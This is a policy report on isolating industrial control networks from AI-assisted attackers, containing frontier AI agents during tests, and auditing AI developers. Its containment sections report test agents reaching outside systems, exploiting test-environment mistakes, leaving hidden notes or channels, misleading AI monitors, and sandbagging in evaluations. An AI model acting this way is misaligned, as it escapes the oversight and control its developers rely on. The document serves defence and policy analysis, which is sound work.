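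6. **Write and test a plan.** The operator decides in advance what will trigger each stage of disconnection, and keeps a printed copy of the plan in case nobody can open the file.

The fifth step is probably the most expensive, because companies have spent years sharing equipment to save money. Control systems may depend on the office network for logins, data storage, backups or the correct time. The operator has to duplicate each service inside the control network or find a way to work without it. Settings such as virtual local area networks are acceptable in the meantime, but the guide describes them as minimally effective and warns against relying on them in the long term.

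Testing should reveal any dependencies that the map missed. The guide recommends disconnecting all the vital systems together, because a pumping station tested alone may keep working only by using a server at another station. During an isolation, staff also have to check that nobody has reconnected the networks, by accident or otherwise.

### A power company disconnects in five stages

The guide gives the example of a fictitious electricity transmission company, which carries high-voltage power from power stations to local networks. The company disconnects in stages as the threat gets worse. The guide lists the stages but leaves operators to work out the consequences, so those in the right-hand column are inferred from what such links usually carry.

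| Stage | What the company disconnects | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to control systems for people working remotely | Engineers at home and outside suppliers can't fix faults, so someone has to travel |
| 2 | Access from elsewhere on the company's premises | Office engineers have to go to the control room or a substation |
| 3 | All links between control systems and other systems | Planning and maintenance software no longer receives live readings, and staff have to bring in updates by hand |
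| 4 | Lower-priority links to other control systems | Staff exchange readings and instructions with some other sites by phone |
| 5 | Every remaining link | The company no longer exchanges data automatically with dispatchers or neighbouring networks |

The first two stages are inconvenient but hardly affect the electricity supply. They also close the routes for operating the equipment remotely, so a company could reasonably use them at the first serious warning, or even leave remote access off by default. The third stage protects the control systems from an intruder in the office network.

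The last two stages affect the grid itself, where supply and demand have to match at every moment. Automatic equipment at power stations would still respond to sudden changes, but people would have to agree on schedules by phone, which is slower and makes mistakes more likely. The company might have to work like this for weeks, so it needs enough trained staff for every shift.

A gradual plan works well when there is some warning, such as an international crisis or an attack on a neighbouring company, but much less well against an intruder as fast as the models in Booz Allen's laboratory. A company that disconnects its remote workers, calls a meeting and waits to see whether the situation gets worse will not reach stage three within 16 minutes. Permanent separation is the better defence against a fast attack, while emergency isolation is more useful for containing the damage and rebuilding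 safely.

### The costs of staying disconnected

An isolated system stops receiving software updates over the network, so known flaws stay unpatched. This is tolerable for a few days, since outside attackers can't reach the flaws. After several months, reconnecting becomes dangerous unless staff install the missing updates first.

Isolation also makes a network harder to monitor. Many companies pay an outside firm to watch for intruders, and that firm can't see an isolated network. A data diode could solve much of this problem by sending records out without letting commands in.

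Staff still have to move some files in and out, usually on USB sticks or other removable media, which can carry malicious software. The usual precaution is to scan them on a separate computer first. The guide acknowledges that this computer may stop receiving updates, so it could miss the newest threats when the operator most depends on it.

A crisis that forces one utility to isolate will probably affect others, so operators may also compete for the same repair engineers, fuel and chemicals. The guide therefore advises them to check in advance that their contracts give them priority, although a supplier can't give every customer priority.

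A large power company can afford to isolate its systems more easily than a small-town waterworks can. Sabin notes that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt service. Small operators should probably start by making their controllers unreachable from the internet and switching off suppliers' access when it isn't needed. These measures cost little compared with a second network and would stop many of the attacks that US agencies have described.

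### Intrusions in which separation held or failed

In a real intrusion similar to AISI's tests, an attacker used AI to break into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and then tried to get into its industrial systems. According to Help Net Security, good passwords stopped the attacker at the industrial gateway. But TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*, which discusses an investigation by the industrial security firm Dragos, notes that the gateway was accessible from the office network and that the AI identified it as a route within hours. Separation had therefore already failed, and a single weak password might have let the attacker in. A data diode at the boundary would have left the attacker with no login to try.

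Some operators leave their controllers reachable over the internet. A group with suspected links to Iran began attacking such controllers in the United States in March 2026 or earlier, according to Help Net Security, and does not need to exploit a software flaw to do so. Its targets include the water and energy sectors and government buildings.

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021 shows what can happen when a company is not ready to run its control systems disconnected from its other networks. Criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down for five days as a precaution. With a tested isolation plan, it might have been able to keep some fuel flowing.

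Even an air gap can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. The plant's control network had no internet connection, and the malware probably arrived on removable media. The attack took years of preparation and almost certainly a state's resources, so air gaps still deter most criminals.

Suppliers are a more common weakness. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that attackers increasingly target the engineering firms and equipment vendors that industrial operators trust. One of these firms may have access to dozens of plants. An operator with an excellent barrier between its office network and its control systems is still vulnerable if a supplier has a private connection that bypasses the barrier.

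#### How many operators are separated

There are no reliable figures for how many operators have separated their control systems. A survey would probably overstate the number, because operators may wrongly believe their systems are separate. The August advisory warns that owners may not realise their controllers are exposed when outside companies have remote access to them.

Internet scans avoid this problem, but they find only controllers that respond directly. They would miss a gateway like Monterrey's, which an attacker could reach only after breaking into the office network. Reported intrusions are not much better. The dozens of water utilities affected are a small share of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, but that count is little help in estimating how many others an attacker could have reached. Having engineers trace the actual connections at a random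 sample of operators would give a much better estimate.

### Services that cannot simply disconnect

#### A bank

A bank that cut every outside connection would stop the service it was trying to protect. Its customers pay by phone and card, its cash machines need responses within seconds, and it exchanges payments with other banks all day.

The CI Fortify guide accepts that complete isolation may not be feasible for organisations that depend on internet-facing services. It advises them to strengthen the boundary around their vital systems, keep the systems that administrators use on a fully separate network, and be ready to rebuild everything quickly. For example, a bank might let its public website send payment requests to the central ledger, but not change the ledger's software or delete its backups. An attacker who took over the website could then cause an outage and perhaps some false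 payments, but would find it much harder to destroy the bank's records.

Disconnecting essential services from other networks does little against fraud. A criminal who has tricked a customer into revealing a password sends the same kind of request as the customer would, and the bank has to let such requests in.

US policy increasingly favours "zero trust" for systems that must stay connected. This approach moves defences from the edge of the network to individual users, devices and resources (Booz Allen Hamilton, 2026). Nobody is trusted automatically for being inside the network, so an employee who has logged in to email still needs separate permission to open a valve. New US mandates extend the approach to operational technology. Booz Allen has an interest in these mandates because it advises the government on this kind of work, but the principle is sound.

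Zero trust is harder to apply to industrial equipment than to office computers. Many controllers are decades old and can't check who sent a command, so the operator has to put a newer device in front of them to do it. Zero trust also leaves the network path in place, so a flaw in the device that checks permissions could still let an attacker through. Zero trust limits what an intruder can do during normal operation, and an operator can combine it with a plan to disconnect in an emergency.

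#### A dispersed water utility

A regional water utility needs network links between its own sites, though its customers, unlike a bank's, don't need to connect to its computers. Suppose a utility controls 200 unattended pumping stations over a telephone company's network. If it cut the links, the pumps could keep running on their last settings, but operators in the control room would not see a burst main or an empty tank. Ten crews who can each visit eight stations a day would need two and a half days to check every station once.

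Attackers have shown interest in scattered energy sites. SecurityBrief US reports that Dragos found a group it calls Electrum had tried to affect equipment at combined heat and power plants and renewable energy systems in Poland. The group had previously focused on the main transmission grid.

The best option for a company with dispersed sites is to have its own communication lines, or at least its own fibres or wavelengths of light within a shared cable. If it has to use a telephone company's network, the guide advises treating that network as hostile and encrypting everything sent over it. Encryption can stop an attacker on the shared network from seeing readings or forging a command to a pump, but not from cutting the line, so the company still needs crews and a plan for working without the line.

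#### When the encryption weakens

If a company relies on encrypted lines to keep its network separate, that separation is only as strong as the encryption. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026), US agencies said on 2 December 2026 that recent AI advances, including discoveries that AI companies had disclosed, affected some of the cryptography now in use. The NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which uses mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers to solve.

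*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA was addressing operators of national security systems, who face a deadline on 1 January under its existing encryption standard, so the call doesn't put a new duty on an ordinary water company. Officials said there was no immediate threat, though researchers expect the attacks to improve. The NSA also asked for "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the whole system.

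Crypto-agility is useful for civilian operators too, because industrial equipment often stays in use for decades. The NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*), presumably to decrypt them later. This is a greater danger for a diplomat than for a waterworks, since a pump reading from ten years ago has little value. But recorded traffic might also reveal a network's layout or a password still in use.

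The greater risk for a utility is that an attacker could one day break its encryption quickly enough to send false commands. It would help to follow CI Fortify's existing advice to encrypt shared lines with a dedicated device instead of the controllers' built-in features. If the encryption method fails, the company with 200 pumping stations can then replace or update 200 encryption devices without changing the controllers. That would still be a large job, so the company should find out now which of its devices can accept a new method. This matters much less for a line that runs entirely over the company's own fibre.

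## Keeping models out of control systems and inside test environments

Disconnecting a control network doesn't protect it from a model the operator installed inside it. Operators have good reasons to install one, since software that predicts a generator failure a month ahead can save a lot of money. AI developers face a similar problem when they test a model good at hacking, because the model is already running on their own computers.

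### AI in the layers of an industrial network

In December 2025 nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, published advice for operators. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks to industrial equipment, and train staff to question its output.
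2. Consider whether AI is the right tool, since an established method may do the job with less risk.
3. Decide who is responsible for the AI system, and test it on separate equipment before connecting it to the real plant.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people can follow what the AI is doing and the plant can run without it.

To illustrate the second principle, the agencies describe a fictional operator who wants to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. Before choosing a product, the operator sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. The only risk the agencies list is that staff might replace a part too early. They could have added that the AI might miss a failure, which would matter more if staff had stopped doing their own inspections.

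Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue Model, which runs from the physical equipment at level 0 to the business offices at levels 4 and 5. The agencies give examples of AI at each level:

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to models elsewhere |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
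| 2 | Supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of a fault and alerting staff |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to staff |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and AI agents that plan work, analyse data and look for threats |

Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models, which do one narrow job, such as estimating when a bearing will wear out. Engineers can compare thousands of these estimates with what happened. Language models typically belong in the office, where they can work on data exported from the plant.

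The agencies think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in an industrial plant, where safety means preventing physical harm. Their main reason is that these models can make up plausible but false information. They also warn that it can be hard to find out why a model made a mistake. The advice predates a year of rapid progress, and newer models may invent facts less often, but a language model that reads emails or maintenance notes can still encounter malicious instructions hidden in the text (prompt injection). A model that reads only voltages doesn't have this weakness, though an attacker could still feed it false readings.

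The agencies are also wary of letting any AI system control equipment directly, because a problem can get worse before staff notice it. They recommend a "human in the loop", someone who has to approve an action before it happens.

### Sending data out without letting the AI in

The agencies prefer a "push-based" design for supplying plant readings to an AI system in the office. The control network sends the data out, and the AI system has no standing access to that network. If the AI system instead logged in to retrieve the readings, it would need a permanent account and an open connection, which an attacker who took over the AI system could also use.

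At a waterworks, for example, a computer in the control network could send pump readings every minute through a data diode to a server in the office, where the model would read them. If criminals hacked the company that supplies the model, they might obtain the readings, but they would have no connection for operating the pumps.

They could still learn something useful. The agencies warn that a central collection of plant data helps an attacker plan a more precise attack, and that network diagrams and control logic remain valuable for years. The models in the Frenos study planned attacks using information about their targets, and an operator who uploads everything to an AI service could leak similar details. Even short-lived measurements can last longer than intended if a developer trains a model on them. An operator should therefore send out only the readings the model needs and keep the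 diagrams inside.

Suppliers can undermine this arrangement. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so a company that replaces an old controller might accidentally create a new route into its network. The agencies advise operators to ask suppliers what AI a product contains, where it runs, whether it works offline and how to switch it off. A national power company can make these demands in a contract, but a small-town waterworks probably has to accept the standard product. It would help if regulators or large buyers got suppliers to include an off switch by default.

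In May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies also issued guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The agencies recommend limiting agents' access to critical infrastructure and starting with low-risk uses, according to CDO Magazine.

### An adviser whose advice staff always follow

Suppose a model in the waterworks' office uses the exported readings to recommend a chlorine dose every hour, and an operator in the control room types it in. The operator has never rejected a recommendation. Is the control system still isolated from the model?

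Although the networks are still separate and the model can't send a command to a pump, the operator relays the model's instructions to the control network. An attacker who took over the model, or falsified the data it uses, could change the dose without entering that network.

Having a person between the model and the equipment still limits the attacker, who can change only the settings the model advises on, and only once an hour. Booz Allen's models moved equipment within minutes because they could send commands themselves. Even a trusting operator would probably question a dose ten times higher than usual, but might not notice one that was slightly too low every hour for a week. The model can therefore still influence the waterworks through the operator, even though it cannot send commands.

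Unquestioning obedience also causes trouble when nobody is attacking. The agencies advise operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model monitors 200 pumps, of which 2 will fail in the next month. It detects 90% of coming failures, but also flags 5% of healthy pumps:

Correct warnings: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

False warnings: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9

Only about 15% of the warnings are correct, so staff who always obey them will replace about ten good pumps a month. If staff learn to ignore the warnings, they will miss the pumps that are about to fail.

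The agencies want staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. At the waterworks, the operator could test the water by hand before making a large change. Engineers could also program the controller to refuse any dose outside a safe range, whoever asks for it. This would prevent the worst outcomes even if the operator stopped paying attention, but not a bad choice within the range. Managers could test the human review by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation during a drill. If nobody objects, the review adds little protection.

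The arrangement also has to work in an emergency. If the waterworks cuts every link to its office, the model stops receiving readings, and an operator who has followed the model's advice for years may no longer know how to choose a dose. The agencies call this skill erosion and recommend a failsafe that returns the plant to conventional automation or manual control. Staff would need to practise using it.

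### Uses and models that governments exclude

#### Nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and China's President Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments are meant to prevent an AI system from starting a nuclear war by mistake. A person in control could also stop someone who had hacked such a system. No government has said it had given AI this decision, so the commitments didn't require anyone to remove a model. They include no inspections, and other countries can't easily check whether a nuclear power is complying.

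The word "informing" matters because nuclear command has its own version of the chlorine adviser. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a second source, ground radar, had detected nothing. A president with a few minutes to decide and a single AI summary of the evidence would formally be in control but might have no practical way to disagree with the summary.

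#### DeepSeek on official devices

Governments have also banned particular models from their own computers. DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, and within weeks Taiwan, Australia and several US states had barred it from official devices. The main concern was that the app sends what users type to servers in China, where the government can require companies to hand over data. The bans therefore protect official information but don't stop criminals from using DeepSeek's models for fraud.

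Removing DeepSeek's app was fairly simple. Australia ordered its government bodies to find and delete the company's products, block new installations and report when they had finished.

The underlying models are harder to exclude. DeepSeek publishes their weights, so a software company can build them into a product with a different name. A copy that runs on a local server doesn't have to send anything to China, but it may have other weaknesses. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task as agents using the American models it tested. An agency can't exclude copies built into other products unless its suppliers disclose which models they use.

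#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the best-documented exclusion of an American model, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in military work. The designation followed a dispute in which Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

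On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

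The government's worry is reasonable up to a point, because an army shouldn't depend on software that its supplier could change or withdraw during a war. But every company that updates its models has some such influence, so this worry alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The designation also does nothing to prevent misuse by criminals. If anything, it excluded a supplier for trying to rule out uses the supplier considered harmful.

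Removing Claude took a lot of work because the military already used it on classified networks. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. CBS News reported on an internal memo that gave commanders 180 days and allowed exemptions for critical work with no alternative. Staff presumably had to find every system that relied on the model, including those run by contractors, then connect and test a replacement.

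Although the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a security risk, other parts of the government still wanted its models. Claude Mythos Preview was one of the strongest hacking models available. CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyberdefence, obtained full access to it in June 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

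### Containing models during tests

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reached the systems of outside organisations in summer 2026. On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responded with ten practices for developers and testers, which it wrote with the NSA and CISA.

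NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) groups the practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff who are ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting evidence; stopping the activity |
| Recover | Strengthening containment before the agent resumes work |
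| Report | Coordinating with those affected; notifying the government; informing the public |

The practices are mainly for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits or weaken human oversight. An action counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricks the agent into an action, the agencies treat it as instructed, so it doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. Most deliberate misuse therefore falls outside the definition.

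Many of the controls would also help against misuse. An agent without internet access can't attack a hospital, whether it acts unprompted or a dishonest employee tells it to. But a developer can't impose the same limits on every paying customer, because many need an agent that can use the internet.

#### Controls at each layer

The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in how a test environment is set up. Even careful testers make such mistakes, as AISI did in its Zero Energy test. The agencies therefore recommend controls at several layers, so that one mistake doesn't give the agent a clear route out:

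| Layer | Recommended control |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the agent exactly what the task is and what is off limits |
| Tools and accounts | Give it only the access that the task requires |
| Host computer | Use a temporary environment for one task, and restrict contact with other agents |
| Network | Allow connections only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway |
| Weights | Block ways to copy the model or run it unmonitored |

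Instructions are the weakest of these controls because they depend on the agent obeying them. The network control works even if the agent ignores its instructions. For example, an agent being tested on whether it can repair a program may need access to one server that holds software packages, so the developer approves that address and blocks the rest of the internet. Copying the packages into the test environment would be safer still, because the agent would then need no outside connection.

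A temporary environment prevents an agent from leaving notes or hidden programs for a later agent, provided the developer deletes everything after the test. The agencies also want developers to look for hidden channels through which agents could communicate.

A model restricted to a bare test environment may behave differently than it would with ordinary tools and an internet connection, so a very strict test could underestimate what customers will be able to do with it. A good compromise is to start with simulated websites and accounts, then add real connections one at a time when the test requires them.

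#### Monitors and outside testers

Another recommendation is to have outside monitoring tools check whether a model is reaching tools or privileges it shouldn't have. Security experts told Johnson that the companies' test environments lacked such monitoring during the summer. A monitor outside the environment is also harder for the agent to disable.

Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain their models under test, because there is so much data to go through. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying on AI alone. An AI monitor can review far more data than a person can, but it may share the tested model's blind spots or be misled by a false explanation. Simple rules can compensate for some of these weaknesses. For example, a gateway can block every unapproved address,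 regardless of the agent's reason for connecting.

The agencies want people and AI systems to attack the controls before a developer relies on them. They advise using AI for this only where an out-of-bounds action couldn't harm a critical system, since the attacking model might escape too. They also recommend working with independent auditors, who may notice assumptions that a company's engineers share.

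#### Stopping a test and starting it again

Before a test begins, developers should write a shutdown policy that states what will cause them to stop the test. They should also build a way to block or terminate an agent quickly, with automatic enforcement where possible, because an agent can do a lot of damage while staff try to reach a manager.

Restarting is less urgent, and the agencies want senior executives personally involved in it. Executives should decide whether to pause or resume a project only after someone has explained the risks to them. This makes it harder for a company to blame a junior engineer later. The commercial pressure remains, since the executives may be the most eager to release the model.

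*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that before a restart, staff should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and find the underlying cause. This requires logs that nobody, including the agent, can alter unnoticed. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, which Hoefer thinks could reveal which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. But a candid report would also help anyone suing the developer, so the developer may prefer to describe a near-miss vaguely or not at all.

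The agencies haven't settled on one description of what developers should report. The October document includes incidents with no outside effects, while an NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The October document's broader definition is more useful for prevention, because a company can learn from an agent that broke out of one test machine into another without harming anyone.

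### Why the practices are voluntary

The three agencies had little power to make the practices compulsory. NIST writes standards but does not regulate companies, CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, and the NSA's authority mainly covers national security systems. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to contain their models in this way. The agencies expect new techniques to change the details and have left the scoring of incidents by severity for future work, so a detailed law could oblige companies to keep using controls that no longer work. This is a better argument for flexible rules than for voluntary ones, because a law could require effective containment and leave the technical details to a regulator.

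The NSA "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt the practices. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has gone further on reporting, saying in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The task force's demand covers jailbreaks and hacks as well as control incidents, so it is more relevant to misuse than the October practices.

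It is hard to tell how many of the ten practices companies follow, because the guidance doesn't require them to publish an account. Some were already following parts of the guidance. Developers used AI monitors before October, and Anthropic had itself reported unintended actions by its models to the government. OpenAI announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This improves coverage, but the announcement doesn't show how often the monitors catch a problem or whether OpenAI has adopted the controls on networks and accounts.

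NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. NIST's plans include updating its general guidelines on cyber incidents, exploring new resources to help developers prepare, and clarifying who is responsible when a developer, a company that deploys its model and a user are all involved. This work covers both misuse and malfunctions. Responsibility is especially unclear when a customer's agent causes harm, because the developer may control the model while the customer controls the accounts and network connections that the agent uses.

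## Audits of AI developers

Developers run most of their safeguards, such as misuse filters and closed test environments, out of public view. When a company says that its filters stop dangerous requests or that its model weights are secure, customers and officials usually have to trust it. An audit lets an outsider check such claims, normally with access to confidential information.

An audit helps stop attackers only if it finds a weakness, such as a filter that a company forgot to switch on for some customers, and someone then fixes it.

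### What makes an assessment an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It calls for auditors to verify what a company says about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against a standard, such as a law or the company's own policy. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work if audits became common. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

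Much of what people call an AI audit is really something else:

| Activity | Who does it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The developer or an outsider | How a model performs on particular tests |
| Company report | The developer | What the developer chooses to disclose |
| Audit | An independent organisation, usually under contract to the developer | Whether the developer's claims are true and its practices meet a standard |
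| Government inspection | Officials, or experts they appoint | Much the same as an audit, but officials can demand access by law |

Suppose a company reports that its model gave no useful help on 500 questions about pathogens. If an outside group repeats the test and gets the same result, the report becomes more credible, but the group has only evaluated the model. An auditor would also ask whether customers use the same version, whether the company left out bad results from other tests, and who decided that the model was safe enough to release.

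An auditor usually needs a company's consent to get information about its models, but an inspector doesn't. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion and deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels":

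| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through its ordinary interface, plus a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any gap between the documents and what staff really do |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, records of computing use, interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, and secret training runs |
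| 3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

The researchers say their cost figures are rough estimates. But even if the second level cost twice as much as they think, it would be less than half a percent of the estimated $490 million xAI spent training Grok 4, so money is not the main obstacle for a leading developer.

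They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought the second level could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment, and the two highest in 2027 at the earliest. The fourth level borrows from arms control and is meant for cases like an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

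### What there is to audit

An auditor checking whether a developer is guarding against misuse can examine the model's abilities, the safeguards around it, the security of the weights and clusters, or the company's compliance with its own policy. Each requires a different kind of access, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

To test a model's abilities, the auditor needs a version without safeguards, because a refusal hides what the model can do. A few weeks of ordinary access can reveal an obvious ability, such as writing working attack code. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests, is harder to detect. The auditor needs to see some of the model's internals to find it, which requires the second level of access.

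To test safeguards, the auditor has to switch the filters on and off and attack them as a determined criminal would. The auditor also has to confirm that customers get the same setup that was tested, since a company can quickly loosen a filter or give the model a new tool. Audits include that check only from the second level up. To test account monitoring, an auditor could open 50 accounts under false names, behave like an attacker, and count how many the company closes. This would give some idea of how much misuse the companies' own threat reports miss.

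Auditing the security of weights and clusters resembles ordinary security testing, which is already an industry. A second-level audit should catch basic failures, but only a third-level audit directly verifies all the important protections. Testing the public product is a poor substitute, because a company can protect its customer accounts very well while leaving the weights exposed to an intruder or a dishonest employee. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

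Evidence that a company complies with its own policy comes mostly from release checklists, records of decisions, and interviews with the staff who made them. At the first level, the auditor reads the policy and talks to a few key people. Finding out whether staff follow the policy when a release is late requires a second-level audit.

Anthropic's paired models show how an accurate audit can mislead. An auditor who tested Claude Fable 5 might correctly conclude that its classifiers block nearly all dangerous cyber requests. But the audit would not have covered Mythos 5, the less restricted version, or how well Anthropic vetted its users. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company.

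The framework is mainly for closed models. An auditor can test an open-weight model before its release and check what the developer left out of the training data, but nobody can audit how thousands of unknown users run it afterwards.

### Which laws require an outside auditor

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it would restrict all uses of frontier AI alike and didn't suit the pace of the technology, according to Lawfare. The state then passed SB 53 without an audit requirement, and New York and Illinois followed with laws based on the same template.

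New York and Illinois kept California's thresholds for compute and revenue. On audits the three laws differ, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, sets out:

| Rule | Is an outside auditor compulsory? | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Nothing compulsory, but the developer must describe any part that outside evaluators played |
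| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nothing compulsory |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 1 January 2028 | Check that a large developer is complying |
| EU code of practice | No, but outside evaluators must normally test the model | Test for systemic risks such as help with weapons |

The California entry comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Advocates pushed for audits in California and New York too, but the provisions were dropped, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

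Illinois's law is therefore the only one of these that imposes a true audit duty. It sets rules for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and for publishing the report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer may comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. Congress has not yet passed such a law, though a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, included compulsory audits (DLA Piper's *US Federal*).

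According to Fortune (2026), the Illinois auditor reviews whether developers follow their own policies. The law requires each policy to cover certain subjects, including the security of the weights, but the company decides how strict its policy is. For example, if a developer's policy is to release a model unless it gives complete instructions for a weapon, an honest auditor could report full compliance even if the model gives most of the instructions.

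The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, nearly reverses this. Developers can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to running their own tests. The code relies mainly on internal checks of how the company manages risk, and asks for outside assurance only where appropriate. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic, but it weakens the rule when many companies need evaluators and there are too few. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

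#### Is transparency enough?

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, published *Regulating the Frontier* in 2026. The paper compares the three state laws and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, on publishing safety frameworks.

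Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, officials might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The group quotes the expert report that preceded the law, which used the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the evidence.

AEI's point is a good reason to keep technical rules out of statute, but a much weaker reason to do without auditors, because an auditor can check a company against its current commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. The report supports that approach but concludes that California still has to strengthen the supply of people who can do the verifying.

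### The White House deadline

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, nor did any Chinese developer.

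The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, hired an outside auditor, and published a plan and timetable for technical controls |
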